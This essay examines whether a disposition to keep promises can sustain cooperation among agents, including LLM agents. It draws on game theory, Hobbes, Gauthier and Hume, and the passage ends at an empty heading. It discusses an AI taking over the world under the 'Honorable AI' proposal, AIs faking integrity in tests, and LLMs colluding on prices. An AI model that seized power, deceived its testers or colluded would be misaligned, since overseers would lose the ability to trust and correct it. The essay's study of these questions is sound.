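# What sustains cooperation among agents besides keeping promises

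## Promises, social dilemmas and the question at issue

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all do better if all cooperate. Friends who split a restaurant bill equally face a mild one. Each can order an expensive dish and pass most of its cost to the others, but if everyone does so, they all pay more than the dinner was worth to them. Human groups cooperate in many such situations, usually for several reasons at once. People mostly keep their word. They also return favours and injuries, care what others think of them, punish cheats, and feel guilty about cheating.

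Artificial agents need not have all of these motives. A designer might try to give them only the first, a settled tendency to keep agreements. Researchers disagree about whether agents built that way could cooperate as people do. A small model of the problem makes the question easier to state.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The simplest social dilemma has two players with two moves each. In the version that Arbital's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, an entry in an online reference work, sets out, two bank robbers are in prison, unable to communicate, and each faces a sentence of one year. Either can betray the other. Betrayal takes one year off the betrayer's own sentence and adds two years to the partner's. If both stay silent, each serves one year, and if both betray, each serves two. A lone betrayer goes free while the partner serves three. Start each player with three points and take one away for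 every year in prison, and the payoffs are these:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2 for you, 2 for your partner | 0 for you, 3 for your partner |
| **You defect** | 3 for you, 0 for your partner | 1 for you, 1 for your partner |

To cooperate is to stay silent. To defect is to take the action that serves oneself at the other's expense.

If your partner cooperates, you get 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If your partner defects, you get 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defection is better either way, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that, for this argument, each player has to know only its own payoffs and need not assume that the other is rational. Uncertainty about your partner doesn't change the result. If you think your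 partner will cooperate with probability *p*, your expected payoff is 2*p* from cooperating and 2*p* + 1 from defecting, so defecting is better by one point whatever *p* is. Two players who reason this way both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each.

The prison story is an awkward example because cooperation between bank robbers is undesirable. The encyclopedia entry offers a friendlier one. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each must choose between keeping their cap and giving it to the other. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2. The payoffs then match those in the table: if they swap, each gets 2; if neither gives, each gets 1; and if only one gives, the giver gets 0 and the other gets 3. Cooperating here means giving up something worth 1 to you so that your partner gets something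 worth 2. Most trade has the same structure whenever one side could take the goods without paying.

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked at the Rand Corporation, an American research institute, are usually credited with discovering the game. In early 1950 they persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in succession. They were interested in what game theorists call non-cooperative games, in which the players cannot make binding agreements, however friendly they are. The mathematician John Nash, commenting on a draft of their report, observed that the players' conduct over a hundred rounds did not settle what would be rational in a single one. Players who expect to meet again have something to lose by defecting, so cooperation is harder to explain when they meet only once.

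### What talking first does to the payoffs

Now suppose the two players talk before they choose, and each says "I will cooperate". If you believe your partner, your estimate of *p* might rise from 0.1 to 0.9. The value of cooperating then rises from 0.2 to 1.8, and the value of defecting rises from 1.2 to 2.8. Defecting is still worth one point more, so if you care only about the payoffs, you will defect whether or not you trust your partner.

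Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain why words fail here when they work well in other situations. They use "cheap talk" to mean messages that do not directly affect payoffs and bind nobody. If two colleagues want to have dinner together and do not much mind where, and Susan says she is going to a particular restaurant, Roberto has good reason to believe her. Her message is "self-signaling" because she would want him to believe it only if it were true, and "self-committing" because she wants to go there once she thinks he believes it. A promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma is neither. The speaker would like the partner to cooperate whatever the speaker means to do, so a liar and an honest player have the same reason to make the promise, and being believed gives the speaker no reason to keep it. Farrell and Rabin's own example is a joint project in which each partner chooses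 high or low effort, for payoffs of 7, 8, 5 and 6, which is the game in the table with five points added to every entry.

They do not conclude that talk is worthless among real people. The speaker in their model tells the truth only when that serves its interests, and they remark that people seem to lie less than such a model predicts. They add that in experiments with moderate stakes, many people act as if they wanted to cooperate as long as the other person does. The result therefore shows only that a promise leaves the outward payoffs unchanged. If a promise changes conduct, it must do so through something in the people who give and receive it.

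### Promises and contracts

In these games, a promise is a stated intention that nothing outside the speaker enforces. On most philosophical accounts a promise also creates an obligation, but the thinner definition is enough for asking whether agents do what they say they will. Thomas Hobbes, writing in the seventeenth century, thought they would not. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) reprints, he held that "the bonds of words are too weak to bridle mens ambition", and that whoever keeps his side of an agreement first, with no common power to compel the other side, merely betrays himself to his enemy. His remedy was a state strong enough to make people afraid of breaking their agreements.

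That remedy turns a promise into a contract, an agreement that somebody enforces, so that breaking it changes the payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Contract Law* (2021) quotes the standard American definition of a contract as a promise "for the breach of which the law gives a remedy". The party in breach usually has to pay the other enough money to leave them as well off as performance would have done.

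Under that rule, if both players in the dilemma agree to cooperate and only your partner breaks the agreement, you have 0 but were entitled to expect 2. Your partner therefore owes you 2, which leaves you with 2 and your partner with 1. If you both break the agreement, your claims cancel and each of you keeps 1. Cooperating is now worth 2 to you whatever your partner does, and defecting is worth 1. Two entirely selfish players will therefore cooperate, provided that the court detects the breach and costs nothing to use. A deposit that the cheat forfeits would have the same effect, and so would a threat, if the partner believed it. Farrell and Rabin note that a prisoner who can credibly threaten to kill an informer has changed the game.

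A contract can protect a buyer's payoff without getting the seller to do what was promised. Suppose a seller agrees to supply a widget for $10 to a buyer who values it at $15, and then a third person offers $16. A seller who keeps agreements would still deliver the widget to the first buyer for $10. Under the contract, however, the seller can take the higher offer, pay the first buyer $5 in damages and come out a dollar ahead, and the buyer is no worse off than if the widget had arrived. Some legal theorists welcome this because the widget goes to the person who values it most, while others object that the morality of promising does not allow the seller to break the agreement in this way.

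### Dispositions, reciprocity and rules

The widget seller who delivers anyway has a promise-keeping disposition, a settled tendency to do what one agreed to do even when breaking the agreement would bring a higher payoff. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cicero treated fidelity to promises as a virtue in its own right, and a particularly Roman one. A promise-keeper is an agent with this disposition, and a promise-breaker is one that promises and then defects when defecting brings a higher payoff. Two promise-keepers who agree to cooperate get 2 each, even in a single meeting with no court and no witnesses. The payoffs here stand for outward gains only (money, goods, years of freedom), and a promise-keeper who has agreed stops choosing by them. This is clearer than adding a private penalty for breaking one's word to the table of payoffs. The disposition covers only what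 was agreed, so a promise-keeper who has agreed to nothing is free to defect.

Other motives depend on how people have behaved, whether or not anyone promised anything. One is direct reciprocity, which means treating a partner as that partner has treated you. If your neighbour waters your plants while you are away in June, you water hers in August. If she had let yours die, you might not have watered hers. Direct reciprocity requires that the partners are likely enough to deal with each other again and that they remember their earlier dealings, but it doesn't require an agreement or a third party.

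Indirect reciprocity is treating an agent as it has treated others. Suppose a new employee covers a shift for a colleague, and someone in another department hears about it. A month later, she lends him her car when his breaks down, although he has never done anything for her. She can respond to his record only because she learned of it from other people. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (2021) describes direct reciprocity as drawing on what an individual remembers of a partner, and indirect reciprocity as drawing on what a group collectively remembers.

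An agent's reputation is what others believe about it based on its past conduct, and much of it spreads through gossip. Dores Cruz, Thielmann and colleagues (2021), in *Gossip and reputation in everyday life*, texted 309 people in the Netherlands four times a day for ten days, asking whether they had shared or received information about someone who was absent or unaware of it. Participants reported 5,284 such exchanges, of which about 61 percent concerned how trustworthy the person discussed was and 15 percent concerned a broken social norm. Receivers rated 63 percent of what they heard as definitely true. When gossip improved their opinion of someone, they were more inclined to help that person later and less inclined to avoid them. The researchers recorded only these stated intentions and did not observe whether anyone helped, but indirect reciprocity depends on this pattern.

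Reputation also affects how people act beforehand, once they know that others will talk about what they do. The employee may cover the shift partly because he expects others to hear of it. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) notes that concern for reputation can lead people to cooperate even with those they will probably never meet again, which direct reciprocity cannot do. But the group needs a shared rule for how to treat people of good and bad standing, and another for which acts raise or lower someone's standing. It has to decide, for instance, whether refusing to help a known cheat is mean or sensible.

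A rule that changes the payoffs, such as a fine or an enforceable contract, requires neither a disposition nor a responsive motive. It has to give cooperation the higher payoff, and any agent that can compare the payoffs will then cooperate.

The differences matter most when circumstances remove one of these supports. If two strangers meet only once, unobserved and with no enforcer, they have no past conduct to reciprocate and no reputation at stake, so only a disposition to keep their word can still get them to 2 each. If the same two people meet every week but never reach an agreement, they have no promise to keep, though reciprocity may serve them well.

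### LLM agents

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of text. In a chatbot, its output is an answer for a person to read. An LLM agent is an LLM that takes actions toward a goal. Software gives the model the goal and a description of the situation, and the model's output names an action, such as sending a message or placing an order. The software carries out the action and reports the result to the model, which then chooses the next action.

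Agents that can message each other can make agreements. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say that developers increasingly deploy LLMs where agents communicate before they act, and that these systems are gaining autonomy in automated trading, supply chain coordination and multi-party negotiation. They single out the danger that an agent will commit itself publicly, others will rely on it, and the agent will privately do something else, as in the prisoner's dilemma with talk. If a purchasing agent pays in advance and the supplier's agent can divert the shipment to a better customer, the purchasing agent is in the same position as Rose when she hands over her cap.

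In people, the motives for cooperating occur together, so someone who keeps promises will usually also resent cheats and mind being thought one. An LLM agent's tendencies come from its training and instructions, which do not guarantee the same combination. An agent might keep every agreement it makes yet not resent a partner that cheated it, or behave the same whether or not others will learn what it did. It may also start each task with no record of earlier ones unless its designers supply it, and without that record it could not return favours from earlier tasks, however strongly inclined to do so. It is uncertain how cleanly training can separate these motives, because the models learn from text that people wrote.

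### The question and three answers

The question is whether a population of agents that reliably keep their agreements, but have none of the other motives, would cooperate as human groups do. Such agents feel no gratitude, bear no grudges, do not care about their reputation, and have no wish to punish.

For two such agents in a single prisoner's dilemma, with time to talk first, the answer is yes by definition. The harder problems are the others that human groups manage: dealing with partners who may be lying, handling situations that no agreement covered, and staying together after one side no longer needs the other.

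Some hold that a disposition to keep promises is enough, because agents that can rely on one another's word can achieve by agreement the cooperation that people achieve through other motives. Others hold that several motives are necessary, since human cooperation depends on overlapping values and an agent with only one of them would fail to cooperate in some cases where the others would lead it to. Still others think that motives matter less than rules and incentives, which can make cooperation benefit agents whether or not they keep promises.

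## The case that a disposition to keep agreements is enough

Anyone who thinks a disposition to keep promises is enough has to explain why an agent would keep its word when it would gain by breaking it. Thomas Hobbes had a character he called the Foole raise this question. Hobbes's own answer is incomplete, and the modern defence of the view tries to complete it.

### Hobbes's Foole

In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes makes it a law of nature that people perform their covenants, or binding agreements. The Foole, an objector he imagines, admits that covenants exist and that people call it unjust to break them. But he argues that because each of us has to look after himself, it is reasonable to break a covenant when doing so brings a benefit. His strongest cases are those in which the benefit includes enough power to escape punishment, as when an heir kills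 his father and becomes the ruler himself.

Hobbes limits his reply to agreements that one side has already performed or that some power can enforce. He argues that nobody can defend himself alone in a world of enemies, so everyone needs allies. A man who breaks a covenant declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him, and no group would knowingly accept such a man. A group might still take him in by mistake, but he cannot sensibly plan his safety around other people's mistakes, so breaking the covenant is a bad plan even if he happens to get away with it.

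Hobbes's answer to the Foole assumes that a person who breaks an agreement "declares" that he thinks it reasonable to do so. He declares nothing if nobody discovers the breach, so a careful Foole would break only agreements he could break in secret. Hobbes has given him a reason not to get caught, which is close to a concern for reputation. Later in the chapter, Hobbes says that some people do the just thing only because they fear the consequences of doing otherwise, but a few have "a certain nobleness or gallantness of courage, rarely found", and would scorn to owe their comfort to fraud or a broken promise. These few have a disposition to keep promises, but Hobbes does not use them to answer the Foole.

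### Constrained maximisers

In *Morals by agreement* (1986), the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier answered the Foole by moving the question from single acts to dispositions. He belongs to a tradition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls contractarianism and traces back to Hobbes. Contractarians hold that working out their best strategy leads self-interested people to act morally.

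Gauthier's lecture *The Incompleat Egoist* (1983) explains where he thinks ordinary self-interest goes wrong. Jane wants to go to a party, but only if Brian stays away. If Brian will go unless his father needs him to deliver pizza, Jane can estimate how likely he is to be absent and choose accordingly. Now suppose that Brian wants to go only if Jane is there. Each must guess what the other will do, and the other's choice depends on a similar guess. Gauthier calls the first choice parametric and the second strategic. He thinks that always taking the act with the best expected result works for parametric choices, such as a shopper's choice among goods at fixed prices. In strategic choices, he argues, people who choose that way get less of what they want than some people who don't.

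His "egoist" is any agent that maximises something it values and whose interests have no necessary connection with anyone else's. Such an agent need not be selfish in the everyday sense. An artificial agent with goals quite unlike ours would fit the definition.

In Gauthier's terms, a straightforward maximiser always chooses the act that brings it the highest payoff, given what it expects others to do. A constrained maximiser usually does the same, but if an arrangement leaves everyone better off than they would be going their own way, it does its part as long as it expects the others to do theirs, even though defecting would bring it more. It defects against a partner that it expects to defect. It is therefore a promise-keeper that is careful about whom it makes agreements with. Hobbes similarly advised that if a man's faults are bad enough to release you from a covenant with him, they should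 have stopped you from making it.

If everyone can see everyone else's disposition, two constrained maximisers who meet in the prisoner's dilemma agree to cooperate and get 2 each. When a straightforward maximiser meets a constrained one, the constrained maximiser sees the other's disposition and defects, so both get 1. The straightforward maximiser would get 3 if anybody cooperated with it, but nobody does. Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, summarises the argument as a charge that the usual theory of rational choice defeats itself. People who always maximise their own utility will often end up with less of it than people who keep mutually beneficial agreements, because often only the second group can make such agreements.

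When a game is repeated, constrained and straightforward maximisers can be hard to tell apart, because both may cooperate for many rounds to keep a partner cooperating. In a round that both players know is the last, a constrained maximiser still cooperates with a partner of its own kind, while a straightforward maximiser defects.

This argument depends on people being able to detect one another's dispositions. If they cannot tell a constrained maximiser from a straightforward one, they will treat both alike, and the straightforward maximiser will do at least as well because defecting always gives a higher payoff. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guesswork but without certainty. How accurate those judgements must be for the argument to hold depends on the payoffs and on how many promise-keepers there are.

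People who know each other well often have this sort of insight. In *Deserving Trust, II*, Critch recalls that he stopped pestering his father about promises because his father kept every one he made to him. Critch argues that your friends decide whether to rely on you by imagining how you would behave in a situation before you are in it. When someone has trusted him and can no longer watch or punish him, he asks whether they would have trusted him if they had foreseen what he is about to do. This question gives him a reason to keep his word even when nobody will find out if he breaks it, whereas the Foole asks only whether anyone will find out.

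### Dropping the disposition once it has paid

Suppose Bill and Rose would each prefer the other's cap, and Rose hands hers over first. On Gauthier's argument, Bill has become a constrained maximiser because that is how to get people like Rose to trade with him. Once he has her cap, his payoff is 2 if he gives her his own and 3 if he keeps both. He no longer needs the disposition to get her to trade. If it was rational to acquire the disposition for the sake of the payoff, it seems equally rational to drop it for the same reason.

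Gauthier replies that we should judge an act by the disposition behind it. As Parfit (2001) describes the position, Gauthier admits that keeping an agreement may be worse for us and that we may know this. He holds that we should try to benefit ourselves through our dispositions, not through our separate acts. If it was rational for Bill to have the disposition, it is rational for him to act on it. If Bill would drop the disposition as soon as he had the cap, he was a straightforward maximiser all along, and Rose would have kept her cap if she could have seen this.

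The second half of the reply is stronger, because it explains why pretending would fail against a partner who can detect it. The first half is harder to accept, and Parfit rejects it. He thinks we can benefit from a disposition that makes us act irrationally, but that the acts remain irrational. Suppose a disposition to carry out threats is beneficial because most victims give in, but one victim refuses, and carrying out the threat would now ruin both sides. On Gauthier's test the ruinous act looks rational because it comes from a disposition that was worth having, and few people would accept that.

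Some game theorists have objected that the idea of a rational player keeping an agreement for a lower payoff is contradictory, because a payoff is just a record of what a rational player would choose. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, avoids the contradiction by treating payoffs as a record of what a player would choose when no other rational agent is involved. The payoffs then leave open what two rational players should do when they face each other.

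Sugden also compares Gauthier's view with what he calls team reasoning. A footballer can pass left or right, and a teammate must run left or right to meet the ball, with no time to speak. They have a 10 per cent chance of scoring if both go left, an 11 per cent chance if both go right, and no chance otherwise. A player who asks "What should I do, given what I expect of him?" will answer "right" only if he already expects the other to go right, but if they ask "What should we do?", the answer is plainly "right". On Sugden's reading, constrained maximisers ask something like the second question in the prisoner's dilemma. They work out what would be best for both, and each does their part if they expect the other to do the same.

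McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, offers a different defence. A resolute chooser adopts a plan and later carries it out because she adopted it, without reconsidering at every step. Imagine three versions of Bill. The first decides afresh at each step. He and Rose both foresee that he would keep both caps, so they don't trade and he gets 1. The second foresees the same thing and pays a third party 0.3 to hold a deposit that he will lose if he cheats. They trade, and he ends with 1.7. The third is resolute. He agrees, hands over his cap and gets 2, without paying a fee. He does best of the three by his own preferences, without having to care about Rose or morality.

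A critic can object that the resolute Bill, with Rose's cap in his hand, turns down a payoff of 3 for one of 2. McClennen can reply that a Bill who would take the 3 would never get the cap, as long as Rose can tell what he is like. They disagree about whether to assess the last act by itself or the plan as a whole, and the payoffs cannot settle that. Gauthier also wanted agents to keep agreements only if the terms were fair by his own theory of fairness, but McClennen points out that the case for a cooperative disposition does not depend on that theory. Gauthier later stopped describing cooperators as people who hold back from maximising.

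Much of this dispute matters less to someone building an agent. People have to be persuaded or raised to keep their promises, but a designer needs only an agent that keeps them, whether or not philosophers would call it rational. One objection to Gauthier even helps the designer. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's reasoning may apply only to a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. This seriously limits a theory of how rational people would choose, because everyone else is choosing too, but artificial agents with fixed dispositions might be much closer to simple rule-followers. The objection applies again to any agent that can reason about its own dispositions and change them.

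### What agreements can replace

Those who think the disposition is enough can argue that agreements will replace the missing motives, such as gratitude and resentment. Two neighbours who feel no gratitude can agree to water each other's plants in alternate months. The members of a trading group can agree to report any breach they see and to refuse to deal with the offender for a year. Each member will then carry out its share of the punishment because it said it would, even though it feels no anger and loses something by doing so.

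They can also prepare for events that nobody foresaw by agreeing in advance on someone to decide disputes. Hobbes makes this a law of nature, because parties who will not bind themselves to accept an arbitrator's decision are, he says, as far from peace as ever. But he did not think that keeping covenants was the whole of social life. His next law after the one on keeping covenants is gratitude, which he treats separately because a gift comes without an agreement. If people expected to regret their gifts, he thought, they would never start to trust or help one another.

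A disposition to keep agreements is easier for a designer to specify and test than the full set of human motives. "Do what you agreed to do" is a short specification. To give an agent the full set, someone would have to decide how long it should bear a grudge, how much it should mind others' bad opinion of it, and what it should do when resentment makes it want to withhold a promised delivery. A tester can check whether an agent keeps its promises by comparing what it agreed to with what it did, but has no equally simple record for checking whether its gratitude was proportionate.

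### The Honorable AI proposal

*Honorable AI* (2025), an online essay whose author goes by Kaarel, considers an extreme version of the idea. Kaarel thinks humanity is likely to lose control of the world to some superhuman AI, and asks whether one trustworthy AI could prevent this. That AI would start at about human level but could quickly become powerful enough to take over the world. It would have to keep its promises even in extreme situations, but it would not need to share human values.

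Its makers would offer it a deal. It would promise to destroy every attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) for a thousand years, and otherwise to disturb human life as little as possible. It would then take half of the universe's resources for its own kind and leave the other half to humans. In return, its makers would connect it to the outside world and stop restricting it. If it refused, they would let it live its ordinary life for a time, then pause its world.

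Kaarel does not expect an AI's answer to the offer to reveal whether it is kind. Dishonourable AIs would also say yes, and most honourable ones would have no particular wish to look after humans without a promise to do so. The makers must therefore find an honourable AI before they make the offer. The promise then gives that AI a reason to treat humans well, even if it regards the task as a long and rather meaningless chore.

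Kaarel argues that such an AI would keep its word because it has two traits. First, it never lies, and it never confuses itself on purpose so that it can say something false. Second, if it wants to become an agent that will do a certain thing, it can, and it can tell whether it has succeeded. When the makers ask for the promise, the AI can answer only with a truthful yes or a truthful no. It prefers the deal to nothing, so it would rather be able to say yes truthfully. It therefore makes itself into an agent that will carry out the task, and then says yes.

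This deals with the problem Farrell and Rabin found in cheap talk, where a liar and an honest player have the same reason to promise, because here the honest agent has to change itself before it can promise. But honesty applies only to what the AI says at the time. Whether the AI still does the job centuries later depends on its ability to commit, which the argument about Bill and the caps gave reason to doubt. Kaarel thinks this ability is rarer among people than honesty and much harder to acquire, especially if the commitment has to survive a great deal of learning and change.

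An agent that always honours its promises might also attract kidnappers, who could force it to promise them half its income for life. Kaarel answers that the agent should choose the policy it would have wanted others to know about beforehand, which means refusing unfair deals even when accepting looks better at the time.

### How rare honour might be

The main argument for the proposal is that honour is a more natural trait than the alternatives. Kaarel imagines evolution running on many planets and picks a random creature of human-level intelligence. Perhaps one planet in a hundred produces creatures with at least the integrity of humans, and perhaps a hundred people alive today, or about one in a hundred million, would be honourable enough for the plan. Multiplying the two gives a one in ten billion chance that the creature is honourable enough. Kaarel believes the chances that it has human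 values or that it would let its makers correct it are each far smaller.

These figures are guesses, and they describe evolved creatures. Kaarel acknowledges that an AI that learned mainly by working on mathematics and technology might be far less likely to turn out honourable. If Anyone Builds It's *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* defends the opposite view, that an AI probably won't value promise-keeping for its own sake. The estimate is compatible with this view too, because a trait can be more likely than the alternatives and still be very unlikely. The commenter TsviBT agreed that honour is much more probable than specifically human values, but suspected that most of what makes an AI hard to correct would also make an honourable one hard to build.

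Kaarel himself doubts that many people would be suitable. In the discussion under the essay, he guesses fewer than 100,000, and maybe fewer than 100. There is no particular person he is more than 90 per cent confident would both make such a promise to aliens and keep it. He is not sure he could make it himself. He would promise to press a button after a year, but he doubts he could honestly promise a long stretch of tedious work. He suspects that most people who are honourable in ordinary life would not be so in a bargain with strange beings who could not punish them. TsviBT goes further and says it would probably be right to break a promise to aliens who were doing something terrible.

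The makers would also have to recognise an honourable AI, which is Gauthier's problem of visibility again. Kaarel would look at its record of keeping promises and at what it had written about Parfit's hitchhiker. In that puzzle, you are stranded in a desert, and a driver who is good at reading faces will take you to town only if you are going to pay him once you get there. You gain nothing by paying once you are in town, but a person who would not pay never gets the lift. The makers would be reading the AI's private discussions, as if the driver could overhear you talking honestly to yourself about what you would do. They would also need to understand those discussions.

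One commenter thought it might be easier to tell whether an AI will keep its promises than whether a person will. Nobody can put a philosopher in the hitchhiker's position, let alone thousands of times with no memory of earlier trials, but researchers can do something like that with a program. They could check, across many kinds of behaviour, whether an AI acts in strange situations as it says it will, and only then rely on what it says about promises.

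Kaarel expects that rewarding AIs for passing tests of integrity would mostly produce AIs that looked honourable in the tests and behaved otherwise when it counted. Even with a short specification of the trait, researchers would still have to specify what the AI was promising. An AI that promised to disturb human life as little as possible would have to understand a good deal about what humans value to work out what counts as a disturbance, even if it did not share those values. Kaarel has no version of the plan that anyone could carry out before somebody else builds a dangerous AI, and he would rather see a ban on building one at all. He calls the plan silly, but also the best answer he knows to how an alien mind could be made safe to release.

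## The case that cooperation needs several motives at once

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that promises alone sustain human cooperation. In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that people are not reliably honourable and that human cooperation relies on an overlap between many different values. They mention this overlap in only one sentence, while arguing that an AI would not keep a deal with its makers.

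People could need overlapping motives for two reasons. Their sense of honour is sometimes too weak to make them keep a promise, and then they need another motive to cooperate. They also cooperate in many situations where nobody has promised anything. An artificial agent that never broke its word would not need another motive to keep its promises, but it would still face situations that no promise covers.

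### How honour may have evolved

Once Bill has Rose's cap, she can do nothing more for him, yet many people in his position would still feel bound to hand over their own cap. Yudkowsky and Soares ask why any species would evolve such a feeling. In the standard explanation, as they give it, people who deal with one another repeatedly offer more help and trade to someone with a reputation for keeping promises. But these benefits come late, and natural selection would have had difficulty producing a person who kept promises only when his reputation was at stake. A general dislike of lying and cheating was easier to evolve and brought most of the same benefits.

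If this is right, honour is a rough substitute for working out what a reputation is worth, so it should sometimes be stronger than that worth justifies and sometimes weaker. People sometimes keep promises they could have broken without anyone knowing. Some have even chosen death over dishonour, which is hard to explain as a way of leaving more descendants. In other cases the feeling is missing. The anthropologist Donald Brown's list of human universals includes the idea of a promise, but If Anyone Builds It notes that not every culture expects people to keep deals with strangers or foreigners. Honour also often fails when one side has become much stronger than the other.

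The explanation fits these facts, but others might too. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that cultures that prize honour may have strengthened it and extended it to more people. They are also explaining only how people acquired the disposition. A designer could try to train it directly, though Yudkowsky and Soares expect the result to differ from human honour in its details.

### Hume's farmers

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), that promise-keeping is not a basic human motive. A father looks after his children out of affection as well as duty, and people help the miserable because they feel for them. But Hume thought nobody would feel inclined to keep a promise unless he already believed he ought to, so something else must have first given people a reason to keep promises.

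In Hume's example, one farmer's corn is ripe today, his neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow, and each could use the other's help. Suppose a farmer who works alone gets 1, and a day of helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the neighbour's by 2. The farmers then face a prisoner's dilemma. They have no particular affection for each other, so whoever helps first has to depend on the other's gratitude, which Hume calls "a slender security". Because the first farmer would be helping to get something back, the second feels less obliged to him and is inclined to be just as selfish. As a result, neither helps and both lose corn.

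People solve this problem by inventing a form of words. Anyone who says "I promise" accepts that nobody will trust him again if he fails. This gives him a selfish reason to turn up on the second day, because he wants to keep exchanging favours with this neighbour and others. Hume calls interest "the first obligation" to keep promises. He says a moral feeling about promises develops later, from public interest, education and the efforts of politicians.

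On this account, the moral feeling, which develops later, makes up for a weakness in interest. A farmer who could skip the second day's work without anyone hearing of it would have no interest in going, but the moral feeling may still give him a reason to. Hume also leaves room for kindness. Friends still do things for each other without expecting a return, and he thinks people use the words of a promise to distinguish these favors from exchanges in which each side wants something. His farmers don't feel this kindness toward each other, so they need promises, which they can rely on because a farmer known to have broken one would be worse off.

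If Hume is right, the disposition to keep promises has never been people's only motive to cooperate. The fact that people mostly keep their promises is therefore poor evidence that an agent with no other motive would cooperate as well as they do. Someone who thinks the disposition is enough by itself can accept this history without giving up that view.

### Trivers and the feelings that regulate favours

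The American biologist Robert Trivers later gave an evolutionary explanation of gratitude, which Hume had thought too weak to rely on. *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (Trivers, 1971) models how natural selection could favour helping others at a cost to oneself, provided that they tend to help in return. Trivers argues that friendship, gratitude, sympathy, trust, suspicion, some aspects of guilt, and moralistic aggression (anger at cheats) are adaptations that regulate this exchange. He thinks each person has tendencies both to help and to cheat.

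One feeling would not be enough to sustain cooperation, because cheating takes more than one form. Time's *Why You Do What You Do*, a magazine article on the biology of social behaviour, explains that in Trivers's model, those who never help and those who openly take favours without returning them lose in the long run, while subtle cheats, who pretend to cooperate, can come out ahead. If your neighbour agreed to water your plants but skipped every other day, and you felt only gratitude, you would go on repaying her in full. Suspicion makes you check the soil, and indignation makes you complain. But with only those two feelings, you might end the arrangement over one honest mistake. She can save it if guilt leads her to apologise and replace any plant that died.

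Later work gave indignation a larger role. *Evolution of Strong Reciprocity* (2000) models behaviour that harms the individual but benefits the group, and that involves more punishment than kindness. In one simulation, about 20 per cent of the population still did not reciprocate. As the Centre for Human Progress points out in *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026), punishers usually lose something by punishing. This makes punishment hard to explain, and it makes enforcing cooperation a cooperation problem itself. An angry person may accept the loss willingly, whereas an agreement to share it would bind only those who had joined.

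Cooperation may not need all of these feelings, even though they evolved together. Trivers's list also includes some forms of dishonesty and hypocrisy, and natural selection doesn't favour the smallest set of motives that would keep a group cooperating.

### How motives cover one another's gaps

A driver who dents a parked car on an empty street has promised the owner nothing, will probably never meet her, and has no witnesses. If he leaves a note with his phone number, guilt or sympathy probably made him do it. In other situations, guilt and sympathy fail and another motive sustains cooperation.

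| Motive | When it fails | What may still produce cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| **Promise-keeping** | Nobody made an agreement, or the agreement has no term for the case | Sympathy, or a wish to return an earlier favour |
| **Direct reciprocity** | The two will not meet again, or one of them forgets what the other did | A promise, or concern for reputation |
| **Concern for reputation** | Nobody sees the act, or the witnesses tell no one | Guilt, or a promise |
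| **Guilt** | The person sees nothing wrong in the act, perhaps because the victim is a foreigner or a rival | Fear of retaliation or of a bad name |
| **Sympathy** | The victim is far away, unknown or disliked | A promise, or concern for reputation |

Having several motives at once could make cheating much rarer, as an invented example illustrates. Sellers in an online market have three motives for sending goods that buyers have already paid for: direct reciprocity, concern for reputation, and sympathy. Each motive fails in 20 per cent of sales, and a seller sends the goods if at least one works. Sellers with only one motive would cheat in 20 per cent of sales. If the three motives fail independently, sellers with all three would cheat in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 of sales, or 0.8 per cent.

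It is optimistic to assume that the three motives fail independently. When buyer and seller are anonymous, the seller does not expect to meet this buyer again, nobody can attach the cheating to his name, and he knows nothing about the buyer that might make him sympathetic. Suppose that 10 per cent of sales are anonymous and that all three motives fail in them. If each motive also fails independently in one in nine of the other sales, it still fails in 20 per cent of sales overall, but all three fail together in 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ of sales, or about 10 per cent. Nearly all the cheating happens in the anonymous sales, and a fourth motive that also depended on knowing the other person would barely reduce it.

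A motive that anonymity did not affect would help much more. If the sellers also had a promise-keeping disposition that failed independently in 20 per cent of sales, cheating would fall to about 2 per cent. That is a good reason to include promise-keeping, but it also suggests an objection to requiring the other motives. A promise-keeping disposition that failed in only 1 per cent of sales would, by itself, allow a tenth as much cheating as the other three motives together. People need several motives because each one is unreliable, but a designer might hope to build an agent with a single reliable motive.

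Copies of one AI model, however, may all stop cooperating in the same situation, whereas different people stop in different ones. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a market in which two competing sellers leave their pricing to the same LLM. In this model, setting up the LLM to give robust and reproducible answers can lead the sellers to collude. If training gave every agent in a population the same disposition to cooperate, a situation that overcame it in one agent would probably overcome it in all of them.

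The example also assumes that one working motive is enough and that the others do no harm. In practice, motives can conflict. A seller who resents a buyer's rudeness may hold back goods he promised to send, and one who feels sorry for a friend may give him goods that a stranger has paid for. The Centre for Human Progress adds that the sanctions that support cooperation can also sustain harmful customs. A full set of motives therefore prevents some failures and causes others. Arithmetic cannot show which effect is larger, but experiments with people give some idea.

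### Cases that no agreement covers

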